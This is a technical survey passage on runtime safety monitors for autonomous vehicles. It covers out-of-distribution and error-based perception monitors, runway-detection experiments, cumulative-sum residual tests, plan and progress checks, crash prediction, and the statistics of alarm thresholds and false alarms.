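Consistency checks compare outputs with each other. If a pedestrian disappears for a single frame, or their outline doubles in size between frames, the perception system has probably made an error. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a version for cars in which a majority of independent perception systems must confirm each object in a safety zone around the vehicle. The monitor raises a flag if the systems' estimates of an object's position differ by more than a tolerance taken from the hazard analysis. This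 check depends on the systems failing independently, which is doubtful for systems trained on similar data.

The 2025 survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* points out that a vehicle also needs to monitor its sensors, the flow of data and the network's response time. A frozen camera feed, for example, can still show a familiar image.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

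Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers have been judging monitors by the wrong standard. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the true answer. A perfect monitor would accept every input in this set and reject every other. Whether an input resembles the training data is a different matter, and a monitor that tests for resemblance can go wrong in two ways. It rejects unfamiliar images that the network handles correctly, which makes the vehicle less useful, and it accepts familiar images that the network gets wrong, which makes it less safe.

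The line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also arbitrary. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. These figures don't show where the images stop being in-distribution. The network's scope, by contrast, has an exact definition, but it applies only to that network and changes whenever engineers retrain it.

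To measure how much the difference matters, they simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector by correctly labelling every image as familiar or OOD. They tested it with two network designs on 27 combinations of familiar and OOD images. The OOD images included new object classes, altered images and deliberate attacks. The detector should have done best with new classes, because the network cannot correctly name an object whose class it never learned. Even there, it typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. It did worse on altered images and attacks. The exact percentage depends on how many familiar images the test includes, and the test used small pictures of single objects, not camera footage from vehicles. Neither limitation changes the conclusion, because any network that makes mistakes on familiar images will have errors that OOD detection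 cannot catch.

Their argument implies that box monitors should use boxes built only from training images that the network classifies correctly. Misclassified images tend to be outliers and stretch the boxes. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision.

Judging a monitor by errors requires labelled examples of the network failing, and the failures in a test set may not resemble those in service. An OOD monitor needs no examples of failure. The argument for judging by errors is therefore a better guide to scoring monitors than to choosing which kind to build, and an experiment on runway images found advantages in both kinds.

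### A test on runway images

Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds of monitor on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used LARD, a public dataset whose training part contains 12,212 synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. Their design domain required a fully visible, marked runway, clear daylight, and an aircraft inside a landing cone:

| Quantity | Permitted range |
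|---|---|
| Distance along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll and yaw | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |

The team kept only the 7,868 training images, about 64%, that lay inside the cone. They divided these by runway, with 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five others for validation. They then trained a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, for 20 passes through the data.

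The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, with one runway in each. A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true outlines was at least 70% (stricter than the usual 50%) of the area they covered together. The team counted a whole image as an error if it contained a missed runway or a false detection.

The ODD monitor checked the landing cone, the OOD monitor checked the four image properties, and the OMS monitor used boxes. An image had to pass all the monitors in use. The team scored the results with measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In the simplified form used here, each is a share of all images:

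- Safety gain is the share that the detector got wrong and the monitor rejected.
- Residual hazard is the share that the detector got wrong and the monitor accepted.
- Availability cost is the share that the detector got right and the monitor rejected.

The last column of the results gives the proportion of rejected images that were real errors, calculated from the safety gain and availability cost.

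| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

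With all three monitors, the share of undetected errors fell from 0.202 to 0.105. Dario and colleagues point out that this drop is nearly the sum of the drops from each monitor alone, which suggests that the monitors catch different errors.

The monitors rejected many images that the detector got right. These made up 31.1% of all images and 39% of the detector's correct answers. The detector was still wrong on 18% of the images that passed, compared with 20% when there was no monitor. The monitors removed 0.097 of the hazard, not much more than the 0.082 that rejecting the same number of images at random would have removed. Only the OMS monitor was clearly better than chance at picking out errors.

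This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce the landing cone whether or not the detector is right. Its availability cost also depends on how many test images lie outside the cone, and an aircraft on a normal approach would seldom leave the cone. The OOD monitor is harder to justify on these images, because adding it to the other two monitors raised the safety gain by 0.023 and the availability cost by 0.108.

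The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The detector found 78.1% of the runways, so it must have failed on at least 21.9% of the images, but the reported hazard without a monitor is 20.2%. The difference is too small to change the conclusions.

### The same test with damaged images

The team then added brightness, fog, Gaussian noise (random speckle) and two sorts of blur to the test images, each at three levels of severity. The recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the damage. Four of the fifteen results show the range:

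| Damage | Hazard without monitor | OOD: residual hazard | OOD: availability cost | OMS: residual hazard | OMS: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe noise | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.769 | 0.085 |
| Medium defocus blur | 0.421 | 0.000 | 0.579 | 0.327 | 0.116 |
| Severe fog | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.213 | 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.326 | 0.108 |

In most cases the OOD monitor removed nearly all the hazard, mainly by rejecting nearly every image. That is the right response to severe noise, because the detector was wrong on four out of five noisy images. In severe fog, however, the detector was still right on 71% of images, and the monitor rejected almost all of those too. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such damage is rare. A better defence of rejecting the fog images is that the design domain excludes fog and the ODD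 monitor had no weather data, so only the OOD monitor could enforce that limit.

Frosted blur of medium severity almost doubled the detector's error rate, but the OOD monitor rejected 19.4% of the blurred images, barely more than the 19.1% it rejected when they were undamaged. The blur evidently left the four image properties within their usual ranges.

The OMS monitor caught few of the errors on damaged images. Dario and colleagues explain that it relies on the detector's internal values, which the damage also disturbs. Missed runways probably also contributed, because a box monitor has nothing to check when the detector finds nothing in a noisy image. The researchers recommend first removing obviously abnormal images with an OOD monitor, then using the OMS monitor on the rest. They also conclude that the monitors are unsuitable for safety-critical systems because they reject too many good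 images.

### From single images to a moving vehicle

The runway test treats every image as independent, but a landing aircraft receives a continuous sequence. Its navigation software can fall back on the previous position estimate when one image is rejected, but not when many in a row are. Images of the same runway are so alike that Dario and colleagues kept them together when they divided the data, so errors probably occur in consecutive images. A residual hazard of 0.105 could mean occasional errors on every approach or continuous errors on one approach in ten, which are very different risks.

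Guerin and colleagues showed that a monitor's scores on individual images can be misleading about how well it works over a whole drive. In a driving simulator, an emergency braking system used a camera-based detector to spot a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. A monitor checked image contrast and looked for objects that appeared too suddenly, and it stopped the car when it found an anomaly. Over 53 runs with various kinds of image damage, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the images with detection errors and wrongly rejected only 6.5% of all images. Yet it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the car's driving time by 80%. The car stopped for good at the first alarm, so one false alarm early in a 220-frame run eliminated the rest of the drive. Slowing down and then resuming would have lost less driving time.

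The general definitions of safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are based on the vehicle's future safety and progress, not on counts of images. Safety gain is how much adding the monitor improves expected safety. Residual hazard is how far expected safety still falls short of what perfect perception would give. Availability cost is how much progress towards the mission the vehicle loses.

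A false alarm can itself be dangerous. Guerin and colleagues' third example is a drone that has lost its position and has to choose a landing area from a camera image. A monitor re-examines each candidate area at full resolution and rejects those that contain roads or buildings. Its safety gain was 0.805 when measured on individual candidates, but only 0.108 when measured on the area finally chosen. If the monitor rejects a good area, the drone may have no better option than opening its parachute where it is. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) reports that the full-resolution check alone still contributed the most to safety among the monitors tested, which suggests that a monitor benefits from information the main network did not use.

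Counting images as right or wrong also gives every error the same weight. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compares two errors in locating a truck ahead of a car. Overestimating the distance is more dangerous because the car may brake too late.

### Recent results on the road and at sea

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested whether a sequence of frames helps a monitor. Theirs is designed to flag frames in which a network that detects road users in lidar scans has missed at least one object in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car. It summarises the network's internal values with statistics such as the mean and maximum, and a second network learns from labelled examples which patterns accompany a miss. It therefore doesn't need a detection to examine, as a box monitor does.

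The AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a frame with a miss a higher score than a frame without one. Chance gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1. The monitor's AUROC was 0.686 with single frames and 0.704 with four frames covering 1.5 seconds, a small but real gain. A monitor based on the detector's confidence had an AUROC of 0.436, worse than chance, probably because misses tend to happen in crowded scenes, where the detector is very confident about some other object.

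When set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the four-frame monitor also raised false alarms on 75.9% of the others. Misses occurred in about 15% of the test frames, so at that setting the monitor would flag 79% of all frames, and fewer than one in five of those would contain a miss. Yatbaz and colleagues present it as a low-cost supporting signal, not as a safety mechanism on its own. The road and runway results both show that catching most errors currently means rejecting a large share of good answers.

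*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) also trains a monitor directly on whether a detector has missed a safety-critical object, in this case a person. The monitor uses features from a large general-purpose vision model, which may supply knowledge that the detector lacks.

Research on autonomous vessels has concentrated more on the vessel's behaviour than on its perception. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) describes a model that predicts a vessel's next state and an autoencoder that checks whether that state is unlike those in the training data, so that the shipmaster can be warned before the vessel reaches it. The method would not reveal that a camera had missed a buoy. It beat two alternatives in most simulated scenarios, but its performance varied between vessels, and it has not yet been tested on data from real operations.

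*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) applies one monitor design to drones, boats and cars. The monitor receives a list of objects detected by the vehicle's perception software and identifies points along the planned path where the vehicle is likely to fail. This could help when the software detects the objects correctly but the situation is strange. The missed buoy would not be on the list, so the boat would still need a separate check on its perception.

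## Detecting deviation in plans and motion

A car can detect every pedestrian correctly and still plan a bad path around them, or plan a good path and fail to follow it. Engineers therefore also monitor the software's plans and the resulting motion. Motion is easier to check because the vehicle already measures its own position, speed and attitude.

### Comparing motion with a prediction

The residual is the difference between the motion a model predicts and the motion the vehicle measures. Suppose the driverless car is travelling at 15 m/s and its controller commands a deceleration of 6 m/s². The model predicts a speed of 14.4 m/s after 0.1 seconds. If the car measures 14.5 m/s, the residual is 0.1 m/s, and the car is slowing at only 5 m/s².

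That shortfall matters for safety, because it raises the following distance the car needs from about 15 m to about 19 m.

Some difference between prediction and measurement is normal, so engineers record these residuals during fault-free driving and divide each new residual by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.05 m/s, a residual of 0.1 m/s has a normalised value of 2. The recordings need to include hard braking, because models are usually less accurate then. The model also needs to include the time the brakes take to build up pressure, or the monitor will report a fault whenever the car starts to brake.

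### The cumulative-sum test

A single normalised residual of 2 is weak evidence of a fault. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one reading in 44 will be at least that high by chance, which at ten readings a second is one every four or five seconds. Raising the alarm limit from 2 to 3 would avoid most of these false alarms, but a steady residual of 2 would then never trigger an alarm.

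The cumulative-sum test looks for residuals that stay high. It keeps a running sum S, which it updates with each normalised residual z:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + z − c)

The allowance c is the amount of residual the test tolerates at each reading. The sum S grows when z is above c and shrinks when z is below it, but never falls below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't delay detection of a later fault. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold.

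Suppose the allowance is 1 and the threshold is 2.5, and the car's brakes weaken after the first reading:

| Reading | Normalised residual | Residual minus allowance | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The alarm comes at the fourth reading, 0.2 seconds after the first high residual. The car travels nearly 3 m in that time. A single spike of 3 would have raised the sum to 2 without triggering an alarm, and a few ordinary readings would have brought it back to zero.

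This version detects only a car that slows too little. Engineers detect one that brakes too hard by running a second sum on the residuals with their signs reversed. Neither sum detects a steady residual below the allowance, however long it lasts. The threshold here is also low for real use, since random errors alone would trigger an alarm a little less than once a minute.

### Wind, slippery roads and currents

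An alarm shows that the vehicle is not moving as predicted, but not why. Each of the example vehicles can produce the same residual for quite different reasons:

| What the monitor detects | Outside cause | Fault in the vehicle | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quadrotor drifts sideways | Wind | Weak rotor | Wind pushes in the same compass direction whichever way the drone faces. The effect of a weak rotor turns with the drone. |
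| The car slows too gently | Slippery road | Weak brakes | On a slippery road, the wheels slow more than the car. With weak brakes, wheels and car slow together. |
| The boat leaves its track | Current | Rudder or thruster fault | A current changes the boat's speed over the ground but not its speed through the water. |

On a long straight leg, position measurements alone cannot show whether a current or a thruster fault is pushing the survey boat sideways. Suppose the boat is heading north at 8 m/s through the water and a current of 1 m/s is flowing east. Satellite navigation shows the boat moving about 7° to the right of its heading, as it would if a thruster fault pushed it to the right at 1 m/s. To distinguish the two causes, the boat needs to turn or measure its speed through the water. If it turns east, the current is behind it, so it moves at 9 m/s over the ground with no sideways drift.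 With the thruster fault, it would still drift to its right, which is now south.

A car can brake less than planned because the road is slippery or because the learned controller commanded too little braking. If the plan requires a deceleration of 6 m/s² and the car achieves only 5, it is moving 0.1 m/s faster than planned after 0.1 seconds in either case. To tell the two apart, the monitor also compares the car's motion with the command. If the car decelerated as commanded, the road and brakes are fine and the command was wrong. The monitor cannot identify a wrong command this way when a single network turns sensor readings directly into motor commands, because there is no plan to check the command against.

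Adaptive software makes faults harder to diagnose. A controller that continually updates its estimate of the wind can attribute the effect of a failing rotor to wind and correct for it. The residual then returns to normal while the rotor gets worse. Engineers can catch this by also monitoring the size of the correction. If the software estimates a wind of 8 m/s while a nearby weather station reports 2 m/s, the drone probably has a fault.

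Spoofed sensor signals can create a false residual or hide a real one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh et al., 2025) explains that civilian drones are easy targets because the satellite signals they use are unencrypted.

The first response to a deviation often doesn't depend on its cause. A car that can only brake at 5 m/s² needs a longer gap whether the road or the brakes limit its braking. The cause matters more when the vehicle has to choose a backup, because a backup controller can correct a bad command but can't improve the tyres' grip.

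### Checking the plan

A residual appears only once the vehicle has started to move wrongly, so checking the plan can give an earlier warning. For example, a three-second plan for a car at 15 m/s covers the next 45 m of road.

One way to check a learned planner is to compare its plan with that of an independent planner, usually a simpler one with hand-written rules. It is usually better to score both plans for collision risk, legality and progress, and raise an alarm if the learned plan scores much worse, than to measure how far apart they place the car at each future moment. This is because two good plans can differ greatly. If a lorry has stopped in the lane, one planner may wait behind it and the other may go round. Three seconds later the planned positions could be 30 m apart, although both plans are safe.

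The planners also need independent information, because two planners that share a list of detected objects will both ignore a pedestrian who is missing from it.

Engineers can also compare each plan with the one before it. Suppose a car makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds, and the latest plan puts it 1.5 m left of the lane centre at a moment when the previous plan had it in the centre. The monitor has to compare positions on the ground at the same clock time, because each plan starts from a different place.

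A single jump in the plan may be the right response to a cyclist who has just come into view. If the plan keeps swinging between left and right while the scene stays the same, the planner is unstable. A cumulative-sum test suits this problem because it can ignore one jump and still detect a series, but it will not detect a planner that makes the same mistake every time.

*Causal Scene Narration* (2026) tests a narrower consistency check on a driving system that uses a vision-language model. The monitor checks for conflicting directions as the car approaches a junction and checks that the car keeps making progress. It hands over to a safety controller when a check fails.

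A plan can be safe for the next few seconds and still make the journey impossible. For example, a car can keep a proper gap from the traffic ahead while staying in a lane that doesn't lead to its exit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts the states a command would lead to and rejects the command if those states are unsafe or make the mission infeasible. When the researchers inserted faulty mission commands in a highway simulator, conventional safety monitors did not detect them, and the new monitor improved mission success. The improvement also depended on having a good fallback, because rejecting a bad command helps little unless the vehicle has a better alternative.

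### Lack of progress

The simplest progress monitor measures the remaining distance along the route. For a quadrotor that normally flies at 12 m/s, it might raise an alarm if that distance has fallen by less than 20 m in the past 10 seconds. Distance travelled is a poor measure of progress because it keeps increasing even when a drone flies in circles.

Vehicles sometimes have good reasons to stop. A monitor for the car could pause its timer at a red light, but it would then never raise an alarm if the perception software mistook a red shop sign for a traffic light. Setting a maximum waiting time solves this, because the monitor then raises an alarm once the limit has passed, even if the software still detects a red light.

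Patrols need a different measure because they have no final destination. In *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026) give each part of the patrolled area an uncertainty score. The score falls while the robot observes that part and rises while it is elsewhere, and the mission fails if any score exceeds a limit. An alarm at the limit would come too late, so they calculate in advance a set of positions and scores from which the robot should be able to stay within the limits. The monitor raises an alarm when the robot leaves this set. It needs the robot's position and the scores, but not access to the navigation software.

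Nenchev and Sotiriadis check each area separately because this takes much less computing time, and they offer a proof that it is equivalent to checking both together. Their small worked example has two areas to observe and a limit of 4. In the worst case, a score grows by 15% every second that the robot is away. Calculating one set for both areas took 3,319 seconds on a laptop, while calculating separate sets took 2.4 and 3.4 seconds.

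The proof's weakness is that it defines the set as the states from which the robot stays within the limits whatever speed and direction it chooses. No patrol can meet that condition, because if the robot stands still, some area's score will eventually exceed the limit. A more useful definition requires only that some choice of movements keeps all the scores within the limits, but then the separate checks are no longer equivalent to the joint one. Suppose the robot is halfway between the two areas and both scores are 3. It can reach either area in two one-second moves, by which time both scores have risen to 3.97. Each area passes its own check, but the robot can't be in both places, and a second later the score of the area it didn't visit reaches 4.56.

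The laboratory trial used a 5 kg wheeled robot in a labyrinth divided into ten parts. In the failing patrol, the robot loitered in some parts and neglected two others. The monitor raised its alarm before the neglected parts' scores reached the limit, produced no false alarms and took 0.3 milliseconds per check. Nenchev and Sotiriadis do not report how many seconds of warning this gave, and three trials per configuration are too few to estimate an error rate. The patrol software was conventional, but the monitor uses only positions and scores, so it should work the same way with a learned controller.

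### Predicting failures from a driving network

Researchers can train a second model to predict when the vehicle is about to fail, instead of defining what counts as a deviation. Most of this work on cars and aircraft, including every experiment described below, has been done only in simulation.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) presents an early example, SelfOracle, built for networks that steer a car from camera images. SelfOracle monitors the images with an autoencoder, but the paper judges it by whether it predicted crashes. It averages the autoencoder's reconstruction error over several frames so that one odd image does not trigger an alarm. To set the threshold, it fits a gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive values) to the errors from normal driving and picks the value that only a chosen share of them should exceed.

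Stocco and Calzana ran 72 simulations with three driving networks on three tracks. Each network drove in normal conditions and in combinations of darkness, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted as a successful prediction only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The best-known version of the monitor gave these results at two settings:

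| Intended false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in normal conditions | False alarms in changed conditions | Correct alarms in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The false-alarm rates are shares of the normal driving windows, and the last column is a share of all alarms. The paper's introduction gives the 77% together with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but in the detailed results the two figures come from different settings. At the setting that predicted 77% of failures, nearly three out of four alarms in changed conditions were false.

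SelfOracle could predict some failures six seconds ahead. Stocco and Calzana advise caution about this figure because they made the weather worse gradually, so the images contained signs of trouble long before the crash. There would be no such warning if a pedestrian stepped into the road.

Like other input monitors, SelfOracle tends to miss failures on familiar images. A later monitor, ThirdEye, therefore uses attention maps, which show the parts of the image that most influenced the driving network. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) measure the network's uncertainty more directly, with ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Three networks in an ensemble agree if they choose steering angles of 2°, 3° and 2°, but if they choose −8°, 1° and 10°, at least two of them must be wrong.

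The method was tested in the same simulator on more than 70 runs with over 250 failures, including some caused by faults deliberately inserted into the networks. It detected 6–15% more failures than SelfOracle and ThirdEye, in most cases several seconds before they happened. The version with separately trained networks detected most failures with no false alarms. That is a large improvement, but the tests covered only lane keeping on simulated tracks.

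### Predicting collisions in traffic

Failures in traffic often involve several parts of the software. A slightly late detection and a slightly optimistic plan may each be acceptable alone but cause a crash together. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) therefore trains a monitor on messages from four modules, which report the detected objects, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and its control commands. Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor examines the last five sets of messages and estimates the chance of a collision within three seconds. Each calculation takes about 2.5 milliseconds.

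They tested the monitor in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. In one scenario, other cars cut in and braked on a motorway. In the other, Apollo crossed a junction where no traffic lights protected it from oncoming and crossing cars. They compared the monitor with three alternatives, after setting every monitor to raise a false alarm on about 5% of safe frames in a validation set. The first alternative estimated time to collision, which is how soon two vehicles would meet if they continued as they were. The second applied the RSS rules. The third was an autoencoder in the style of SelfOracle that used the module messages instead of images.

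The counts below follow from the published percentages. A dash marks the one count that the percentages do not determine.

| Monitor | Motorway: collision runs with an alarm (of 25) | Motorway: safe runs with an alarm (of 50) | Junction: collision runs with an alarm (of 99) | Junction: safe runs with an alarm (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0 | – | 99 | 33 |
| RSS | 3 | 7 | 32 | 8 |
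| Autoencoder | 24 | 50 | 82 | 32 |
| EvoEye | 25 | 42 | 98 | 26 |

EvoEye missed only one collision in 124, but it also raised an alarm in most of the safe runs. Even a 5% false-alarm rate is too high when one false alarm is enough to interrupt a run and motorway runs averaged more than 400 frames. The time-to-collision monitor raised an alarm in every junction run, so its perfect detection score there doesn't show that it can distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones.

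The median warning time was 4.2 seconds on the motorway and 2.8 seconds at the junction, where the time-to-collision monitor gave 1.1 seconds. A car at 15 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds to stop, so 2.8 seconds is just enough if it starts braking almost immediately. With 1.1 seconds, it would still be moving at about 8 m/s when that time ran out.

The motorway figure is harder to interpret. EvoEye learned to predict collisions within three seconds, but at least half of its first motorway alarms came more than four seconds before the crash, on frames that the researchers had labelled safe. Some of these alarms may have detected early signs of danger, but others were probably false alarms that happened to occur before a crash, since the monitor also raised alarms in 42 of the 50 safe runs.

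The frame-by-frame results are better evidence that EvoEye can recognise danger. It flagged 49% of the frames in the last three seconds before a motorway collision and 65% of those before a junction collision, compared with 11% and 35% for the best alternatives. A stricter setting, intended to give false alarms on 1% of frames, reduced safe junction runs with an alarm from 26 to 4, but EvoEye then detected only 64 of the 99 junction collisions.

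Cheng and colleagues improve the monitor by searching for new traffic scenarios in which its predictions are wrong and retraining it on them. On dangerous situations it had previously missed, the retrained monitor scored up to 13.2 points higher on a combined measure of detection and false alarms than monitors retrained on scenarios chosen in other ways with the same simulation time.

### Aircraft and boats

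Some monitors forecast a safety measurement instead of estimating the chance of a crash directly. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) applies this to a driving system and to an aircraft that follows a runway centreline by camera. The monitor predicts a range of possible future values and bases its alarm on the unfavourable end. For example, if an aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline, a cautious monitor would raise an alarm when the most likely forecast is 6 m but there is a 5% chance of more than 11 m. He and Schumann also study centreline following in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, and link their analysis to the European aviation regulator's objectives for machine learning.

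Forecasts are least reliable in situations that are rare in the training data. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by learning a range for each probability. For example, simulated runs might show that a vehicle waiting beside the runway drives onto it between 10% and 30% of the time. When estimating the risk to a landing aircraft, the monitor uses the value in the range that makes a collision most likely. The range is wide for rare situations and narrows as more data arrive.

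In a simulation of two robots, an ordinary model with single probabilities underestimated the collision risk in almost half of the test sequences, while the cautious model almost never did. On a small version of the landing problem, the cautious monitor came close to the error rates of an ideal monitor. Skurka and colleagues draw no strong conclusions about the larger landing problems, because every learned monitor they could test was far from the ideal and the computation for the largest problem did not finish within 12 hours. The method also requires engineers to choose the right variables to describe the situation, and it was less accurate when some were missing.

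Controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn a reward, need monitoring in unfamiliar wind and other disturbances. In the thesis *Evaluating Runtime Monitoring for Reinforcement Learning-Based Flight Control*, Zubyk (2026) tests a monitor that enforces formal design constraints while such a controller flies between waypoints in simulation, under normal and disturbed conditions, and weighs safety against mission success and computing load. Many training methods also produce a network that predicts future reward, which offers another possible signal. If the controller keeps earning less than predicted, its situation probably differs from training. The prediction can be wrong in the same unfamiliar conditions as the controller, so this check works best alongside a residual test.

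At sea, *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* also relies on forecasting. Boats need much longer forecasts than cars. The survey boat takes 20 seconds to stop from 8 m/s, so a car's three-second horizon would be far too short. Longer forecasts also give errors more time to grow. If the model omits a 1 m/s current, its predicted position will be wrong by 20 m after 20 seconds, so the monitor needs an estimate of the current before it can give a useful warning.

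## Setting alarm thresholds and testing the monitors

Most of the monitors described so far produce a number, such as a residual or a collision probability, and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more deviations, and sooner, but also produces more false alarms. In the runway test's terms, missed deviations add to the residual hazard and false alarms add to the availability cost.

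### Missed deviations, false alarms and warning time

Suppose a steering fault makes the driverless car's normalised residual grow by 1 every second, and the car leaves its lane after six seconds. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the random errors are independent and normally distributed. The third column of the table describes a milder fault, which holds the residual at an average of 3.

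| Threshold | False alarms per hour | Chance that one reading misses the milder fault | Warning before the car leaves its lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 819 | 16% | 4 s |
| 3 | 49 | 50% | 3 s |
| 4 | 1.1 | 84% | 2 s |
| 5 | 0.01 | 98% | 1 s |

The car needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 15 m/s, so a threshold of 4 gives too little warning. A threshold of 3 gives enough, but it causes a false alarm every 74 seconds, which passengers would not accept. No threshold in the table is good enough. The engineers need either a better signal, such as a cumulative sum of several readings, or a response mild enough that frequent false alarms are tolerable.

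Results across a range of settings are worth asking for, because a single setting doesn't show this trade-off. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which studies robots run by vision-language models, varies the permitted false-alarm rate from 1% to 100% and plots the monitor's accuracy against its detection time.

### From checks to hours

A monitor that runs ten checks a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm per check gives an average of 3.6 false alarms an hour, or one about every 17 minutes. If the alarms are independent, about 45% of ten-minute delivery flights would have at least one. Reducing the rate to one false alarm in 100 hours would require a chance per check of 1 in 3.6 million.

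A false-alarm rate therefore means little until one knows whether it applies to a check, an hour or a whole flight.

### How many alarms are true

Suppose one flight in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 95% of the dangerous flights and raises a false alarm on 2% of the safe ones. In 100,000 flights:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous flights | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe flights | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

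Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5%, are true. Even detecting all 100 dangerous flights would raise that share to only 4.8%. To make half the alarms true, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

The monitor can be worthwhile even though most of its alarms are false. It raises 21 false alarms for each true one, so if every alarm triggers a landing, and landing prevents the accident when the alarm is true, the monitor is worth using as long as an accident is more than 21 times as bad as an unnecessary landing. This is likely if the vehicle lands at a nearby pad, but much less likely if it opens a parachute over a street.

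Tests can make a monitor's alarms look too reliable because they include far more failures than occur in service. In the junction test by Cheng and colleagues, three-quarters of all runs ended in a collision, as did 79% of the runs in which EvoEye raised an alarm. If only one run in 1,000 ended in a collision and EvoEye's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one in 800 runs with an alarm would end in a collision.

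### Requiring repeated alarms

One way to reduce false alarms is to act only when two checks in a row raise an alarm. If false alarms were independent, the chance of two in a row would be 1 in 100 million, and for the monitor with 3.6 false alarms an hour, false alarms would trigger action only about once every 2,800 hours.

In practice the second check usually happens under the same conditions as the first, because low sun in the camera or a gust of wind lasts much longer than the tenth of a second between them. If half of all false alarms are followed by another at the next check, the rule still produces 1.8 false alarms an hour, 5,000 times as many as it would if the checks were independent.

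Requiring more consecutive alarms before responding removes more false alarms but delays the response. At ten checks a second, waiting for five alarms in a row adds 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 6 m. Adding a second signal with different weaknesses usually helps more. For example, low sun can blind a camera for several seconds but doesn't affect radar.

### Conformal calibration

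Engineers can also set a threshold from recorded runs without assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. Conformal calibration does this in five steps:

1. Choose a score that rises when something is wrong, such as the normalised residual.
2. Record K normal flights, separate from those used to build the monitor.
3. Keep only the highest score from each flight.
4. Choose δ, the share of safe flights on which a false alarm is acceptable. Sort the K scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
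5. Use that score as the threshold, and raise an alarm when a later flight exceeds it.

With 99 flights and a δ of 5%, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th score. If a new safe flight is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores. The flight raises a false alarm only if that score is among the five highest, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

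With too few runs, the calculated position is higher than K, so the threshold becomes infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*). A false-alarm rate of 5% per flight requires at least 19 flights, 1% requires 99 and 0.1% requires 999.

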